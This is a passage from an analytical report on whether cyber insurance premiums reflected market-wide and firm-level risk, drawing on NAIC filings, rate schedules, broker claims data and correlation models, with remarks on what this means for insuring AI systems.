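- Among companies that bought similar cover, did those that paid more go on to have larger losses?
- Did the controls that insurers required reduce losses, and by how much?
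- Has pooling claims data, as CyberAcuView's members do, made insurers' predictions more accurate?
- Can insurers estimate the damage from one event that hits many customers, or do their models give widely different answers?
- Do tests of AI systems predict which ones will later cause losses?
- When the law requires companies to buy insurance, do insurers compete by assessing them more carefully or by asking fewer questions?
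- Do the precautions that insurers demand against ordinary losses also make catastrophes less likely?

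## Whether cyber premiums kept pace with losses

American insurers report their cyber business every year to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of the state regulators. Comparing total premiums in these filings with the claims that followed tests how informative premiums are across the whole market. Premiums have exceeded claims every year so far. But the steepest price increases came after losses had jumped, and since 2024 prices have fallen while losses have grown.

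### The record from 2016 to 2025

The table below covers US-based insurers. The premiums and policy counts come from the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021), its 2025 report of the same name and, for 2025, Hinton. The insurance broker Aon and the rating agency AM Best calculated most of the loss ratios from the same filings. The range for 2023 comes from the American Academy of Actuaries, which states that the ratio averaged between 40% and 50% from 2022 to 2024.

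| Year | Premiums ($ billion) | Policies (million) | Premium per policy ($) | Loss ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 794 | – |
| 2017 | 1.89 | 2.60 | 726 | 32 |
| 2018 | 2.03 | 3.00 | 677 | – |
| 2019 | 2.26 | 3.31 | 682 | 45 |
| 2020 | 2.75 | 4.02 | 685 | 67 |
| 2021 | 4.83 | 3.75 | 1,288 | 66 |
| 2022 | 7.26 | 3.91 | 1,856 | 45 |
| 2023 | 7.25 | 4.37 | 1,659 | 40–50 |
| 2024 | 7.08 | 4.37 | 1,621 | 49 |
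| 2025 | 7.46 | 5.84 | 1,277 | 53 |

The average premium per policy is only a rough guide to price, because it includes cheap additions to other business insurance, which made up 55% of policies but only 4% of premiums in 2024. The number of these additions rose by 54% in 2025, which explains most of that year's drop in the average premium. Without them, the average fell by only about 5%.

In the years up to 2019, cyber insurers' margins were shrinking even though the market looked stable. The average premium per policy fell by 14% between 2016 and 2019. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* reports that the frequency of claims rose by 172% over the same years. Even if that figure measures total claims rather than claims per policy, claims grew much faster than the number of policies, which rose by 57%. Insurers could absorb the increase because they had started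 with a very low loss ratio.

In 2020 the loss ratio rose by 22 points to 67%, the highest since the filings began. Aon's analysis, summarized in *Number of US Cyber Insurers, Premiums, and Loss Ratio Grew in 2020*, attributes this mainly to growth of more than half in the size of the average claim. The average premium per policy rose by just 0.4% in 2020, though brokers reported price increases of 10% to 30% in the last quarter of that year. In each quarter of 2021 the average increase exceeded 25%, according to figures from the Council of Insurance Agents and Brokers in InsuranceNewsNet. Total premiums grew by 75% in 2021 and by another 50% in 2022, although insurers had slightly fewer policies in 2022 than in 2020.

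*US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* (Aon, 2022) found that the loss ratio had only slipped to 66% in 2021, despite higher prices. One reason is that insurers earn a premium gradually. If a customer renews at a higher price on July 1, half of the new premium counts toward the following year's ratio. Losses were also still growing. If each year's earned premium was roughly the average of that year's written premium and the previous year's, claims cost about $1.7 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021 and $2.7 billion in 2022. *US Cyber Insurers' Performance Improved in 2022 Amid Favorable Trends* reports that the ratio was back at its 2019 level of 45% in 2022. It fell because earned premiums grew faster than claims, more than doubling in two years.

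Prices then began to fall. In its 2025 report, the NAIC cites an estimate that worldwide rates had dropped 22% from their mid-2022 peak. In the United States, AM Best counted eight consecutive quarters of cuts up to March 2026. The number of claims rose by almost 40% in 2024 and by 20% in 2025. An AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News said that prices had risen immediately during the ransomware surge, but that this time the price cuts were accelerating as the loss ratio rose.

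These cuts may have been reasonable. Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target range for loss ratios. The 2022 ratio was near the bottom of that range, so insurers had room to charge less, and the 2025 ratio was still inside it. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* says the market could rebalance gradually, or insurers could keep undercharging until losses force a sharp correction like the one in 2021.

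### Two large events that barely moved the ratio

Trout thinks insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well, partly because large events have not disrupted their loss ratios. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, but the American loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years, and premiums stayed stable through 2019.

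The size of the market makes this inference doubtful. American insurers earned roughly $1.8 billion in cyber premiums in 2017, so a loss ratio of 32.4% puts their total claims at about $0.6 billion. Most of the $3 billion must have fallen on policies outside these figures, such as property policies with silent cover or policies from foreign insurers. The ratio stayed low because American cyber policies paid little of the NotPetya losses, so it does not show whether insurers had charged enough for an attack of that kind.

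By July 2024, when a faulty software update caused the CrowdStrike outage, the cyber market had grown almost fourfold. Estimates of the insured loss ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. If American insurers had paid all of it, their 2024 loss ratio would have been 6 to 21 points higher than without the outage. The ratio was still 49%, and the NAIC reports that rates fell by an average of 5% in the last quarter of the year. Insurers can evidently bear a loss of this size without raising prices. But even the highest estimate was about a tenth of one year's worldwide cyber premiums, so the outage was a mild test of how insurers price catastrophes.

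### Pandemic or adaptive attackers

Neither side claims that insurers foresaw the losses of 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes them to the pandemic, which led to hurried remote work and an anxious public that criminals could deceive. He therefore sees the episode as a failure to price pandemics and considers cyber pricing otherwise sound. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers failed to predict how attackers would change their methods, and that this could happen again at any time.

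The dates of the claims would help separate these explanations. Losses should have been normal until about March 2020 if the pandemic was the main cause, but climbing before then if attackers had already found more profitable methods. The NAIC's yearly totals are too coarse to settle the matter, but they show the loss ratio rising from 32% in 2017 to 45% in 2019.

Losses also seem to have outgrown premiums at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cyber cover. Insurance Thought Leadership groups policies by the year in which they began and projects their final loss ratios. The ratio rises from 37% for policies that began in 2015 to 129% for those that began in 2019. Some of the 2019 policies ran well into 2020, so the pandemic could have caused part of the increase. But if sales were spread evenly over the year, only about a third of the cover fell after the start of March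 2020. If the first two thirds had performed as well as the 2015 policies, the last third would have needed a loss ratio of about 300% to bring the total to 129%, whereas the American ratio for the whole of 2020 was 67%. The Lloyd's policies were therefore probably already doing much worse before the pandemic.

The growth in average claim size also fits the second explanation somewhat better. Weak home connections would mainly increase the number of claims, by letting more attackers in. But according to the NAIC's 2021 report, criminals who had previously only locked a victim's files were now also threatening to publish them, which would make each claim larger. This evidence is not conclusive, since an attack might also cost more when a company's technicians are working from home.

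Some evidence also supports Trout. Complaints of cybercrime to the FBI rose from about 250,000 a year between 2008 and 2018 to more than 750,000 a year in 2020 and 2021, though this comparison omits 2019, the year that matters most here. Trout also argues that loss ratios and premiums have returned to their pre-pandemic levels, as one would expect after a temporary shock. The loss ratio did return, but premiums in 2024 were still more than three times their 2019 level, and the NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) notes that the market had not returned to the easier conditions it had before 2020.

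Multiplying the loss ratio by the premium per policy gives an insured loss of about $310 per policy in 2019 and $790 in 2024. A shift toward larger policies may explain some of this increase. Remote work also outlasted the pandemic, so losses that stayed high afterward do not rule out Trout's explanation. Still, losses probably began to rise before the pandemic, which then made the rise much steeper.

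The cause of the losses matters less for judging the premiums than Trout's argument requires. A cyber policy pays for a ransomware attack whether a pandemic or a new criminal technique made it easier, so an accurate premium has to allow for both. Trout compares cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism cover and concludes that insurers do well with risks they recognize, even if they are unsure of the numbers, but fail badly with risks that never occurred to them. An AI premium would have the same weakness, because it could account for the kinds of failure insurers had thought of and still leave out the one that caused the largest loss.

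### How poor forecasts can produce good loss ratios

Most cyber policies last a year, so an insurer that has charged too little can raise its price at the next renewal. An insurer that makes no forecasts and always charges last year's claims divided by 0.6 would have a loss ratio of 60% while claims are steady. If claims double and stay at the new level, the ratio rises to 120% for one year and then returns to 60%. The average over ten years would be 66%, which looks healthy even though the insurer failed to anticipate the only change in claims. The American record from 2019 to 2022 looks similar, with a jump in the loss ratio followed by a recovery once prices had caught up.

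Raising premiums after losses works if the insurer can survive the losses and has plenty of customers to pay the higher premiums. A catastrophe at one of a few frontier AI developers might meet neither condition. Trout and colleagues doubt that this approach would work even for ordinary losses from AI agents, because claims data would always lag behind the technology.

Insurers can also protect their loss ratios by covering less. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million and pays $167,000 for full cover. If the chance doubles and the insurer cuts the policy limit to $5 million, the insurer's expected payout is still $100,000 a year. It can keep the same premium and 60% loss ratio, while the company now bears $100,000 a year in expected losses. Insurers did something like this during the ransomware surge. According to the NAIC, insurers cut limits from $10 million to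 $5 million in some industries and raised the share of each loss that customers had to bear. The recovery in 2022 therefore came partly from narrower cover, and the rise in premiums understates how much more expensive each dollar of cover became.

Uninsured losses don't affect the ratio. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached government agencies and companies through a supplier's software, was important for national security but, as Trout notes, largely uninsured. Even reported incidents often cost insurers nothing. In the NAIC's 2024 data, American insurers closed 28,555 claims without a payment and 9,941 with one, so the number of claims is a poor guide to the cost of attacks. Many of the unpaid claims may have been precautionary notices or losses too small for the policy to cover, so the figures don't measure how often insurers refused to pay.

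The risk of a catastrophe has almost no effect on the loss ratio until one happens. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by the insurer Coalition that an event expected once in 250 years would cause $30 billion in insured losses in the United States. That is more than three times a year's American cyber premiums, but spread over 250 years it comes to $120 million a year, or less than 2% of the premiums for 2024. The loss ratio rose by more than four points in 2025 alone, so nobody could tell from it whether insurers had charged for this risk at all.

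Low ratios are just as hard to interpret. By Trout's standard, a ratio under 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much, and the 2017 ratio was well below that. But 2017 prices could have been reasonable if insurers were building up capital for a catastrophe that didn't come. Ratios for single companies are even more erratic. Starr, which ranked tenth among American cyber insurers in 2023 and 2024, reported loss ratios of 0% in 2023, 96% in 2024 and less than 4% in 2025.

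The latest market ratios may also change, because they include estimates of what unsettled claims will cost. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports a shift toward claims by third parties, which take longer to settle. According to Insurance Journal, AM Best sees signs that final losses will exceed insurers' estimates. The 53% ratio recorded for 2025 could therefore be too low, in which case insurers were cutting prices based on results that looked better than they were.

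### Prices and the AI-assisted attacks of 2026

In autumn 2026 insurers faced another sudden change in how attackers worked. *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that clients of the broker Marsh recorded 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. Marsh's head of cyber insurance for the United States and Canada attributed a significant number of the incidents to AI. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) reports that Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of claim notices in October. Sompo's claims were running at 2.5 times their average over the previous year.

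Insurers had some warning in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Prices still kept falling, according to a Moody's analysis that Recamara (2026) describes in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, published in early September. In mid-October, Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) described the same combination. According to the NAIC's newest report, which Hinton covered that month, the falling rates did not yet reflect several growing threats. One was the speed of attackers, who needed about 10 hours on average to exploit a newly found software flaw, down from 2.3 years in 2018.

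When claims rose, insurers first responded through underwriting and prevention more than price. Sano reports that Japanese insurers were becoming selective about which customers they accepted, and that Sompo planned to monitor customers' systems for weaknesses from December. In mid-November the insurer Coalition still described higher premiums as a possible result of AI attacks (Underhill 2026, *Coalition*). The research company GlobalData forecast that worldwide cyber premiums would grow by 10% in 2027, after 6.9% in 2026. But it expected this growth to come from businesses responding to the attacks, which can increase total premiums without raising the price of a given policy.

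Insurers may have had little reason to act sooner. Tokio Marine expected its losses to stay within the assumptions of its original annual plan. If claim costs doubled for the last three months of a year that would otherwise have ended with a 53% loss ratio, the ratio would be about 66%, the same as in 2021. Insurers still made money that year, when AM Best estimated that claims and expenses took 92% of their premiums. If the doubling lasted a full year, the loss ratio would rise to 106%, and insurers would lose money even before paying their expenses.

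Claims therefore rose before prices did, as in 2020. The first large round of renewals since the surge will be in January 2027, and any price increases then would come about three months after the claims and nine months after the Mythos announcement. Such increases would also be hard to interpret, because inquiries at Sompo about buying more cover had tripled. Prices could rise because customers wanted more insurance, even if insurers had not changed their estimates of the risk.

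## Whether cyber premiums told safer firms from riskier ones

The pricing formulas that American insurers file with state regulators are better evidence of whether insurers charged riskier companies more than market-wide loss ratios, which cannot show this. In filings from about 2007 to 2018, a company's size had a large effect on its premium, while its security usually had a much smaller one. Insurers have since collected better information about security, but they use some of it to decide whom to insure rather than what to charge, so that part has little effect on premiums.

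### The formulas that insurers filed

State laws forbid insurance rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", so differences in price are supposed to reflect differences in risk. Insurers in the regulated part of the market must file their policy wordings, application questionnaires and pricing formulas, called rate schedules. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017, which contained 34 different questionnaires and 69 rate schedules. The schedules don't cover policies sold in a less regulated market, where insurers don't have to file prices.

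Nineteen of the 69 schedules used a flat rate, although four of these made a basic adjustment for hazard. Romanosky and colleagues' presentation of the same research gives an example aimed at small businesses. The insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, which gives a pure premium of $99.60. It set aside 35% of the premium as its loading, so it charged $99.60 ÷ 0.65, or about $153. Every customer paid the same, so the price did not reflect any differences between firms.

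The other 50 schedules started with a base premium, usually based on revenue or assets, and multiplied it by rating factors. Thirty-nine of these schedules included security questions. More than half of all the schedules therefore took some account of security, which qualifies Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that most insurers price by revenue and industry. But the count does not show how many customers bought policies under each schedule, or how much their answers changed the price.

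The questionnaires were better at measuring what a company could lose than how well it protected itself. Half had 26 questions or fewer, and the longest had almost 70. Insurers asked in detail about the number and type of personal records a company held, because these affect the cost of a breach. They asked little about the layout of its computer systems. They often asked whether a company had a security policy, but not what the policy required. Only one questionnaire had a question about security spending.

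Insurers had little evidence for the factors they chose. In 56 of the filings, they explained to regulators how they had set their prices, and many began by admitting that they had no credible loss data. Some relied on published surveys or their own staff's judgment, and several copied their competitors. Others borrowed from older kinds of insurance. One insurer estimated the trend in cyber losses from ten years of claims against people who manage other people's money, because that insurance had similar limits. Another had received no claims for three years. With so little data, an insurer could not check whether the companies it charged more were riskier.

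### One premium worked out

*The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) reproduces part of a rate schedule filed in California. Each pair of columns below is a separate list, and the insurer picks one row from each. The deductible is the part of a loss the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and the hazard class reflects the customer's industry.

| Revenue ($ million) | Base premium | Deductible | Factor | Limit | Factor | Hazard class | Factor |
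|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | $1,914 | $10,000 | 1.00 | $500,000 | 0.809 | 1 | 0.804 |
| 10–20 | $2,603 | $25,000 | 0.95 | $1 million | 1.000 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 20–50 | $3,502 | $50,000 | 0.89 | $2 million | 1.132 | 3 | 1.497 |
| 50–100 | $5,225 | $100,000 | 0.82 | $3 million | 1.245 | 4 | 1.905 |

A retailer with $50 million in revenue falls into hazard class 2. If it wants a $1 million limit and a $25,000 deductible, its premium is:

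*$5,225 × 0.95 × 1.000 × 1.000 ≈ $4,964*

The retailer would pay $1,818 if it were in the smallest revenue band and $9,456 if it were in the highest hazard class. Insurers' filings often let the underwriter assessing an application adjust the price for other characteristics by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. If this insurer applied that range to security, the retailer would pay between $3,723 and $6,205, so the worst-protected company would pay about 1.7 times as much as the best-protected one. Under some other schedules, the largest companies paid 100 times as much as the smallest, though they also usually had more to lose.

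Some schedules gave security more weight. In one that Romanosky and colleagues present, the insurer asked whether the company had a written security policy and whether it reviewed the policy every year. A company that answered yes to both got a factor of 0.80 to 0.90, and one that answered no to both got 1.10 to 1.20. The highest factor is 1.5 times the lowest. Because the insurer multiplied its factors together, a second one with the same range would raise that ratio to 2.25. The filings do not show how often underwriters used the highest and lowest values. A company could get this discount even if its staff ignored the policy.

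For many companies, the savings were too small to pay for better security. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, an Oxford thesis by Woods (2019), describes a schedule in which ten security questions each changed the price by around 5%. A company needed good answers to all ten to get the full 25% discount. On a premium of $4,964, that discount is worth $1,241 a year and a single answer about $248. Discounts of this size date from the start of the market. According to a getAbstract book summary, a policy created in 1997 and underwritten by AIG started at $2,500 a year, with 25% off for companies that held a security certificate.

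### Deciding whom to insure

Woods also questioned underwriters at nine insurers in the UK and analyzed 11 application forms containing 1,043 questions. Eight of the nine insurers regularly used such forms, and seven interviewed the applicant's technical staff by telephone. Three used automated tools to assess risk, and only one regularly did on-site audits. The forms had relatively few questions about some subjects that underwriters considered important, such as who can access which systems.

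Several underwriters said that technical controls had more effect on whether they offered cover than on what they charged. One said that keeping good logs would not earn a company a 10% discount. Another said that when many insurers were competing, underwriters avoided asking questions because they were desperate for the revenue. Nine insurers is a small sample, but this last remark directly supports Schwarcz and Wolff's view that competition weakens risk assessment.

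An insurer that screens applicants carefully can know much more about their risk than its premiums show. Suppose it can distinguish companies with a 1% yearly chance of a large loss from those with a 3% chance. If it rejects the riskier group and charges everyone else the same premium, an outsider who sees only the premiums will think it can't tell companies apart. The list of rejected applicants would show that it can, but insurers don't normally publish that list.

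### Inferring expected losses from prices

Woods and colleagues tried to infer insurers' expected losses from their filed prices. Their method relies on insurers quoting the same company different prices for different limits and deductibles. In the schedule above, raising the retailer's limit from $1 million to $2 million adds $655 to the premium. The insurer pays out of that second million only when a loss exceeds the first. If the premium contained no loading, the chance of a loss exceeding any given amount in that range would average about 0.066%. The first $500,000 of cover costs $4,016, which implies an average chance of about 0.8% on the same assumption. Prices at several limits therefore show how quickly the insurer thinks losses become less likely as they grow.

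The full method has six steps:

1. Calculate an insurer's price for every combination of limit and deductible it offers to one hypothetical company. Woods and colleagues used a retailer with $50 million in revenue and obtained 6,828 prices from 26 schedules filed in California.
2. Choose a type of probability curve for the company's yearly loss, and starting values for the numbers that determine its shape.
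3. Use the curve to calculate the insurer's expected payment under each policy. With deductible *D* and limit *L*, the insurer pays nothing on a loss below *D*, the loss minus *D* on a larger one, and never more than *L*.
4. Treat each expected payment as the predicted price, and find the average percentage difference from the filed prices.
5. Adjust the curve and repeat until the predictions stop improving. The computer tests many curves at once and moves each toward the best ones found so far.
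6. Repeat this for several types of curve, keep the best one for each insurer, and average the results across the 26 insurers.

The name "County Fair" refers to Francis Galton's method of averaging fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox. No single type of curve fitted every insurer. The gamma distribution fitted best overall, but the prices it implied differed from the filed prices by 22% on average. According to the averaged curve, the retailer had a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million.

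For a retailer with $50 million in revenue, the expected liability loss came to $428,000 a year. That is about 60 times the average base premium for liability cover in the 26 schedules, which was $7,211, typically for a $1 million limit. The estimate is so high because the method extends each curve far beyond the limits that insurers sold. More than half of the $428,000 comes from losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, which a retailer of that size could not pay. Almost all of the probability of such losses comes from the curve for a single schedule. That schedule offered limits of no more than $5 million, so its prices contained no information about losses in the billions.

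Within the range of the limits, the method can recover the shape of the loss distribution insurers assumed, but it cannot separate those losses from the loading. Woods and colleagues assume no loading, so their estimates are too high. If insurers were aiming for a 60% loss ratio, the expected losses would be 60% of the estimates.

Averaging the 26 insurers helps only if they make different mistakes. Woods and colleagues acknowledge the danger of groupthink, which is serious given the evidence that insurers copied each other's prices. If most of them had copied one bad guess, the average would be close to that guess.

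The method also can't show how much safer one retailer is than another. Woods and colleagues set all the security factors to 1 because underwriters had so much discretion over them, so the result reflects a retailer's revenue and industry but not its security. A regulator who applied the method to AI premiums would face the same problem, and would learn nothing about losses above the highest coverage limit insurers sell.

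### Scans, required controls and claims

Since those filings, insurers have gained ways to check what applicants tell them. Coalition looks for remote-access services that a company has left open to the internet. (Woods now works there, according to Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation*.) Peterson's *Cyber insurance and Data* describes how Coalition included technology variables in a Florida rate filing, so at least some of this information now enters the pricing formula. Trout and colleagues report that partnerships with cloud providers have made smaller policies profitable. These providers may be able to see settings that an outside scan would miss.

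The questions have also become more specific. At-Bay's *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2026) asks which software a company uses to detect attacks on its computers, and whether somebody monitors that software around the clock, during business hours or not at all. An insurer learns more from this than from asking only whether the company has such software, but the company can skip the monitoring question or answer "unknown".

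Coalition's *Cyber insurance pricing shouldn't be a secret* reports that exposed remote-desktop services accounted for 40% of cases in 2021, up from 29%. These appear to be shares of policyholders with a claim. The figures are suggestive but incomplete, because the risk they imply depends on how many companies had exposed services. If 10% did, those companies were about six times as likely as others to make a claim. If 40% did, they were no more likely to. Coalition also uses this information to turn away poorly protected companies, so some of its effect will again be missing from premiums.

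The broker Marsh compared companies' answers about their controls with their claims. In *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk*, Stransky reports how many times more likely a claim was at companies without each control than at companies with it. The last column below is calculated from the other two figures.

| Control | How many times likelier a claim was without it | Companies that had it | Share of claims from companies without it |
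|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure system settings | 5.58 | 96% | 19% |
| Management of administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 | 35% | 84% |
| Advanced protection for individual computers | 2.23 | 82% | 33% |

These differences are large compared with the discounts in the filings. If the average claim cost the same in both groups, companies that managed administrator rights should have paid about 66% less than those that didn't, which is far more than the 25% discount. Some of the difference probably reflects other factors that insurers already charged for.

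The first control has the largest ratio but would be less useful for setting most companies' prices. An insurer could use it to identify a small group of very risky applicants but would learn little about the other 96%. Multifactor authentication has a similar limitation now that many insurers require it.

Marsh's ratios don't prove that the controls prevented claims, because companies that lack one basic control probably lack others too. An insurer can still use a control to set prices, since it only needs to know which companies are likely to make claims. But if the control is mainly a sign of good management, a badly managed company that installs it for the discount will pay less without becoming much safer. As more companies do this, the control will predict risk less well.

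In *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, Romanosky (2022) proposed combining insurance application data with claims data to find out which controls reduce risk the most. This would require data from many companies because serious incidents are rare. Woods estimates that at an incident rate of 0.3% a year, a trial would need more than 8,600 organizations to detect that a product halved the rate. Cyber insurers have enough customers for such a trial, but there could never be enough frontier AI developers for one.

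### Whether some insurers are better at choosing customers

If some insurers are much better than others at assessing companies, their results should be better too. Trout and colleagues point to the gap in loss ratios between the quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest and the quarter with the highest. It was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020.

Chance alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose many equally skilled insurers each sold 1,000 of the $167,000 policies in the earlier example to identical customers and expected ten claims of $10 million. Each additional claim would add six points to an insurer's loss ratio. In a typical year, the luckiest quarter of the insurers would average about six claims and the unluckiest quarter about 14, so their loss ratios would differ by about 48 points. Large insurers receive many more claims, which reduces the role of luck, but small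 ones may receive fewer. Real claims also vary greatly in size, which makes results less predictable.

If every insurer's loss ratio had risen in 2020 by the same proportion as the market's, the gap would have grown from 53 points to about 79, slightly more than it did. The wider gap therefore does not show that skill became more important during the ransomware surge.

A better test would rank insurers by their 2019 results, group them by rank, and compare the same groups in 2020. The gap between the groups would mostly disappear in the second year if luck had caused all of it, so a gap that remained would mean the insurers differed in some lasting way. Starr's erratic recent results show how unstable a ranking can be, although one insurer's results are little evidence about the rest.

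Even a stable ranking could have causes other than skill in assessing companies. An insurer could keep its loss ratio low by charging more, excluding more kinds of loss, or specializing in safer industries, even if it couldn't tell which of two similar companies was riskier.

Similar caution applies to the German survey of insured companies that Trout and colleagues cite. Insurers reject some applicants with weak security, and careful companies may be more likely to want cover. Insured companies could therefore be safer than uninsured ones even if insurers did nothing to improve their customers' security.

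Insurers report their total premiums, losses, claims and policies to the NAIC, but not what each customer paid or which security controls it had, so the data don't allow a direct test of whether premiums reflected each firm's risk.

### How lawyers keep causes out of claims data

Insurers can compare their own customers, but they often don't learn how a breach happened. Lawyers often direct the investigation of a breach because American law lets a company withhold some communications with its lawyers, and some documents prepared for a lawsuit, from the people suing it.

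*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. It found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements, and limit investigators' direct contact with the company. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that lawyers often advise investigators not to write formal reports or list the necessary repairs, and that lawyers restrict access to any documents the investigators do produce.

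Court decisions have given lawyers reason to be cautious about breach reports. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2021 Pennsylvania case in which a company had to hand over its breach report because the court decided that litigation was not the main reason for writing it. In a 2023 New Jersey case, a company that had disclosed a short report lost protection for the full one. A company that gives its insurer a detailed report to help with pricing could therefore help people who sue it.

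The insurer still knows what the company said in its application and how much the claim cost. This is enough to calculate ratios like Marsh's, but those ratios can understate how well a control works. Suppose multifactor authentication reduces the yearly chance of a breach from 4% to 1%, but a quarter of the companies that say they have it left some accounts unprotected and still face a 4% chance. The average chance for all companies that answered yes is 1.75%. The control appears to make a breach about 2.3 times less likely, but installing it fully makes a breach four times less likely. An investigator's report would show which breaches began with an unprotected account. Without that report, the insurer will offer too small a discount to companies that installed the control properly and too large a discount to those that didn't.

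Missing reports also prevent insurers from warning other customers. Woods simulated an insurer with four customers facing the same attacker. In one version with moderate uncertainty about the attacker, each customer learned only from attacks on itself and was successfully attacked in 10% of rounds. When the insurer told all four which weakness the attacker had used, the figure fell to 5.4%. The simulation assumes that all the customers share the same weaknesses and that the insurer always learns which one the attacker used. In practice, insurers often don't learn this when lawyers control the investigation.

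## When one event hits many policyholders at once

Even an insurer that knew exactly how well each customer protected itself would have to charge extra for losses that customers suffer together. Accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once, raises the capital an insurer must hold for its worst years, even when it doesn't raise the expected loss. Customers pay for that capital through their premiums. When much of the risk is shared, this charge can be several times the expected loss, which makes the differences between careful and careless customers hard to see in their premiums.

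### What correlation does to a premium

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. An insurer that covers them all expects to pay $10 million a year, so the pure premium is $10,000 per company. The insurer also needs money for bad years. Suppose it prepares for the total that it expects to exceed only once in 200 years, and its investors want 10% a year on the capital this ties up. Leaving aside expenses and other loadings:

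*premium = pure premium + 10% × (1-in-200-year total − expected total) ÷ number of companies*

If the losses are independent, the insurer receives an average of ten claims a year, and more than 19 in fewer than one year in 200. It therefore needs to hold $9 million more than it expects to pay. That capital costs $900,000 a year, or $900 per company.

Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a shared event, which happens once in 100 years on average and hits 500 of the 1,000 companies at random. Each company has a 0.5% chance per year of a loss from this event and a 0.5% chance of a separate loss, so the expected total loss is still $10 million a year. But the shared event happens more often than once in 200 years, so the insurer has to be able to pay for it. The 1-in-200-year total loss rises to about $500 million, and holding the extra capital costs $49 million a year.

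| | Independent losses | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1-in-200-year total | $19 million | about $500 million |
| Capital charge per company | $900 | $49,000 |
| Premium per company | about $11,000 | about $59,000 |
| Saving for a company that halves its separate risk | $5,000 (46%) | $2,500 (4%) |

The dollar saving halves because only half of the company's risk is now separate. The percentage saving falls much further because most of the premium is now a capital charge that the company's own precautions don't affect.

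An insurer can reduce the charge for independent losses by growing. With 10,000 customers of the same kind, that charge would fall from $900 to about $270 per company. The charge for the shared event would stay at about $49,000 per company however many joined, as long as the event still hit half of all customers.

The capital charge also makes it hard for an outsider to learn about a company's separate risk by comparing premiums. If one insurer thinks the shared event would hit 500 companies and another thinks 400, their premiums will differ by about $11,000, more than four times what a company saves by halving its separate risk. The assumed frequency matters even more. If an insurer assumed the event came once in 250 years, it would fall outside the 1-in-200-year standard, and the premium would drop below $8,000. A decade of claims could hardly show which frequency is right.

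Real capital charges are usually smaller and less abrupt. An insurer that also covers fires and car crashes can hold some of the same capital against all of these risks, because they rarely cause large losses in the same year. Many insurers also base their capital on the average loss in their worst years instead of a single cutoff.

Correlation also makes it more valuable to know which companies depend on the same supplier. Suppose the shared event always hits the same 500 companies because they all use one supplier. An insurer that didn't know who used it would charge everyone $59,000. An insurer that did know would charge those 500 about $113,000 each and the other 500 little more than $5,000, so a company that used the supplier could save far more by switching than by improving its own security.

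### Correlation within a company and between companies

Some events disable many systems inside one company without affecting any other company. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, a 2006 paper by Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria, distinguishes this internal correlation from global correlation, which links separate companies in an insurer's portfolio. Their example of high internal and low global correlation is an insider attack, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis of the paper. A dishonest employee may be able to damage most of an employer's systems but has no access to those of other companies. Worms and viruses can spread both within and between companies. The Mydoom virus infected an estimated one million computers within five days.

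Böhme and Kataria argue that internal correlation, between failures within one company, affects whether the company wants insurance, while global correlation, between failures at different companies, affects what the insurer charges. A company whose 100 servers fail independently has a fairly predictable repair bill and can pay it from its own budget. If all 100 fail together, the company may need insurance. The easiest losses to insure are therefore those that devastate one company without hitting others. Böhme and Kataria simulated a market to find which combinations of the two correlations would let it thrive. They also estimated the correlations from attacks on a honeynet, a network of decoy computers. Those estimates are rough, and an attack on a decoy is very different from an insured loss.

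Many uses of AI combine both kinds of correlation. If a company relies on one model to answer customers, write code and make payments, all three could fail together, which gives the company a good reason to buy cover. But if thousands of other companies rely on the same model, that cover is expensive to provide.

### When losses have no stable average

A year can also be terrible because of one enormous loss. Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. With an α of 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times rarer. With an α of 0.7, it is only about five times rarer, so larger losses contribute more to the average than smaller ones do. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and collecting more data doesn't produce a stable average because larger losses keep turning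 up. With an α of 0.7, collecting ten times as many claims typically makes their average about 2.7 times as high.

Some estimates of α for cyber losses are below 1. There is also some evidence that α has been falling for malicious attacks, but not for losses caused by negligence. A falling α means that extreme losses are becoming relatively more common.

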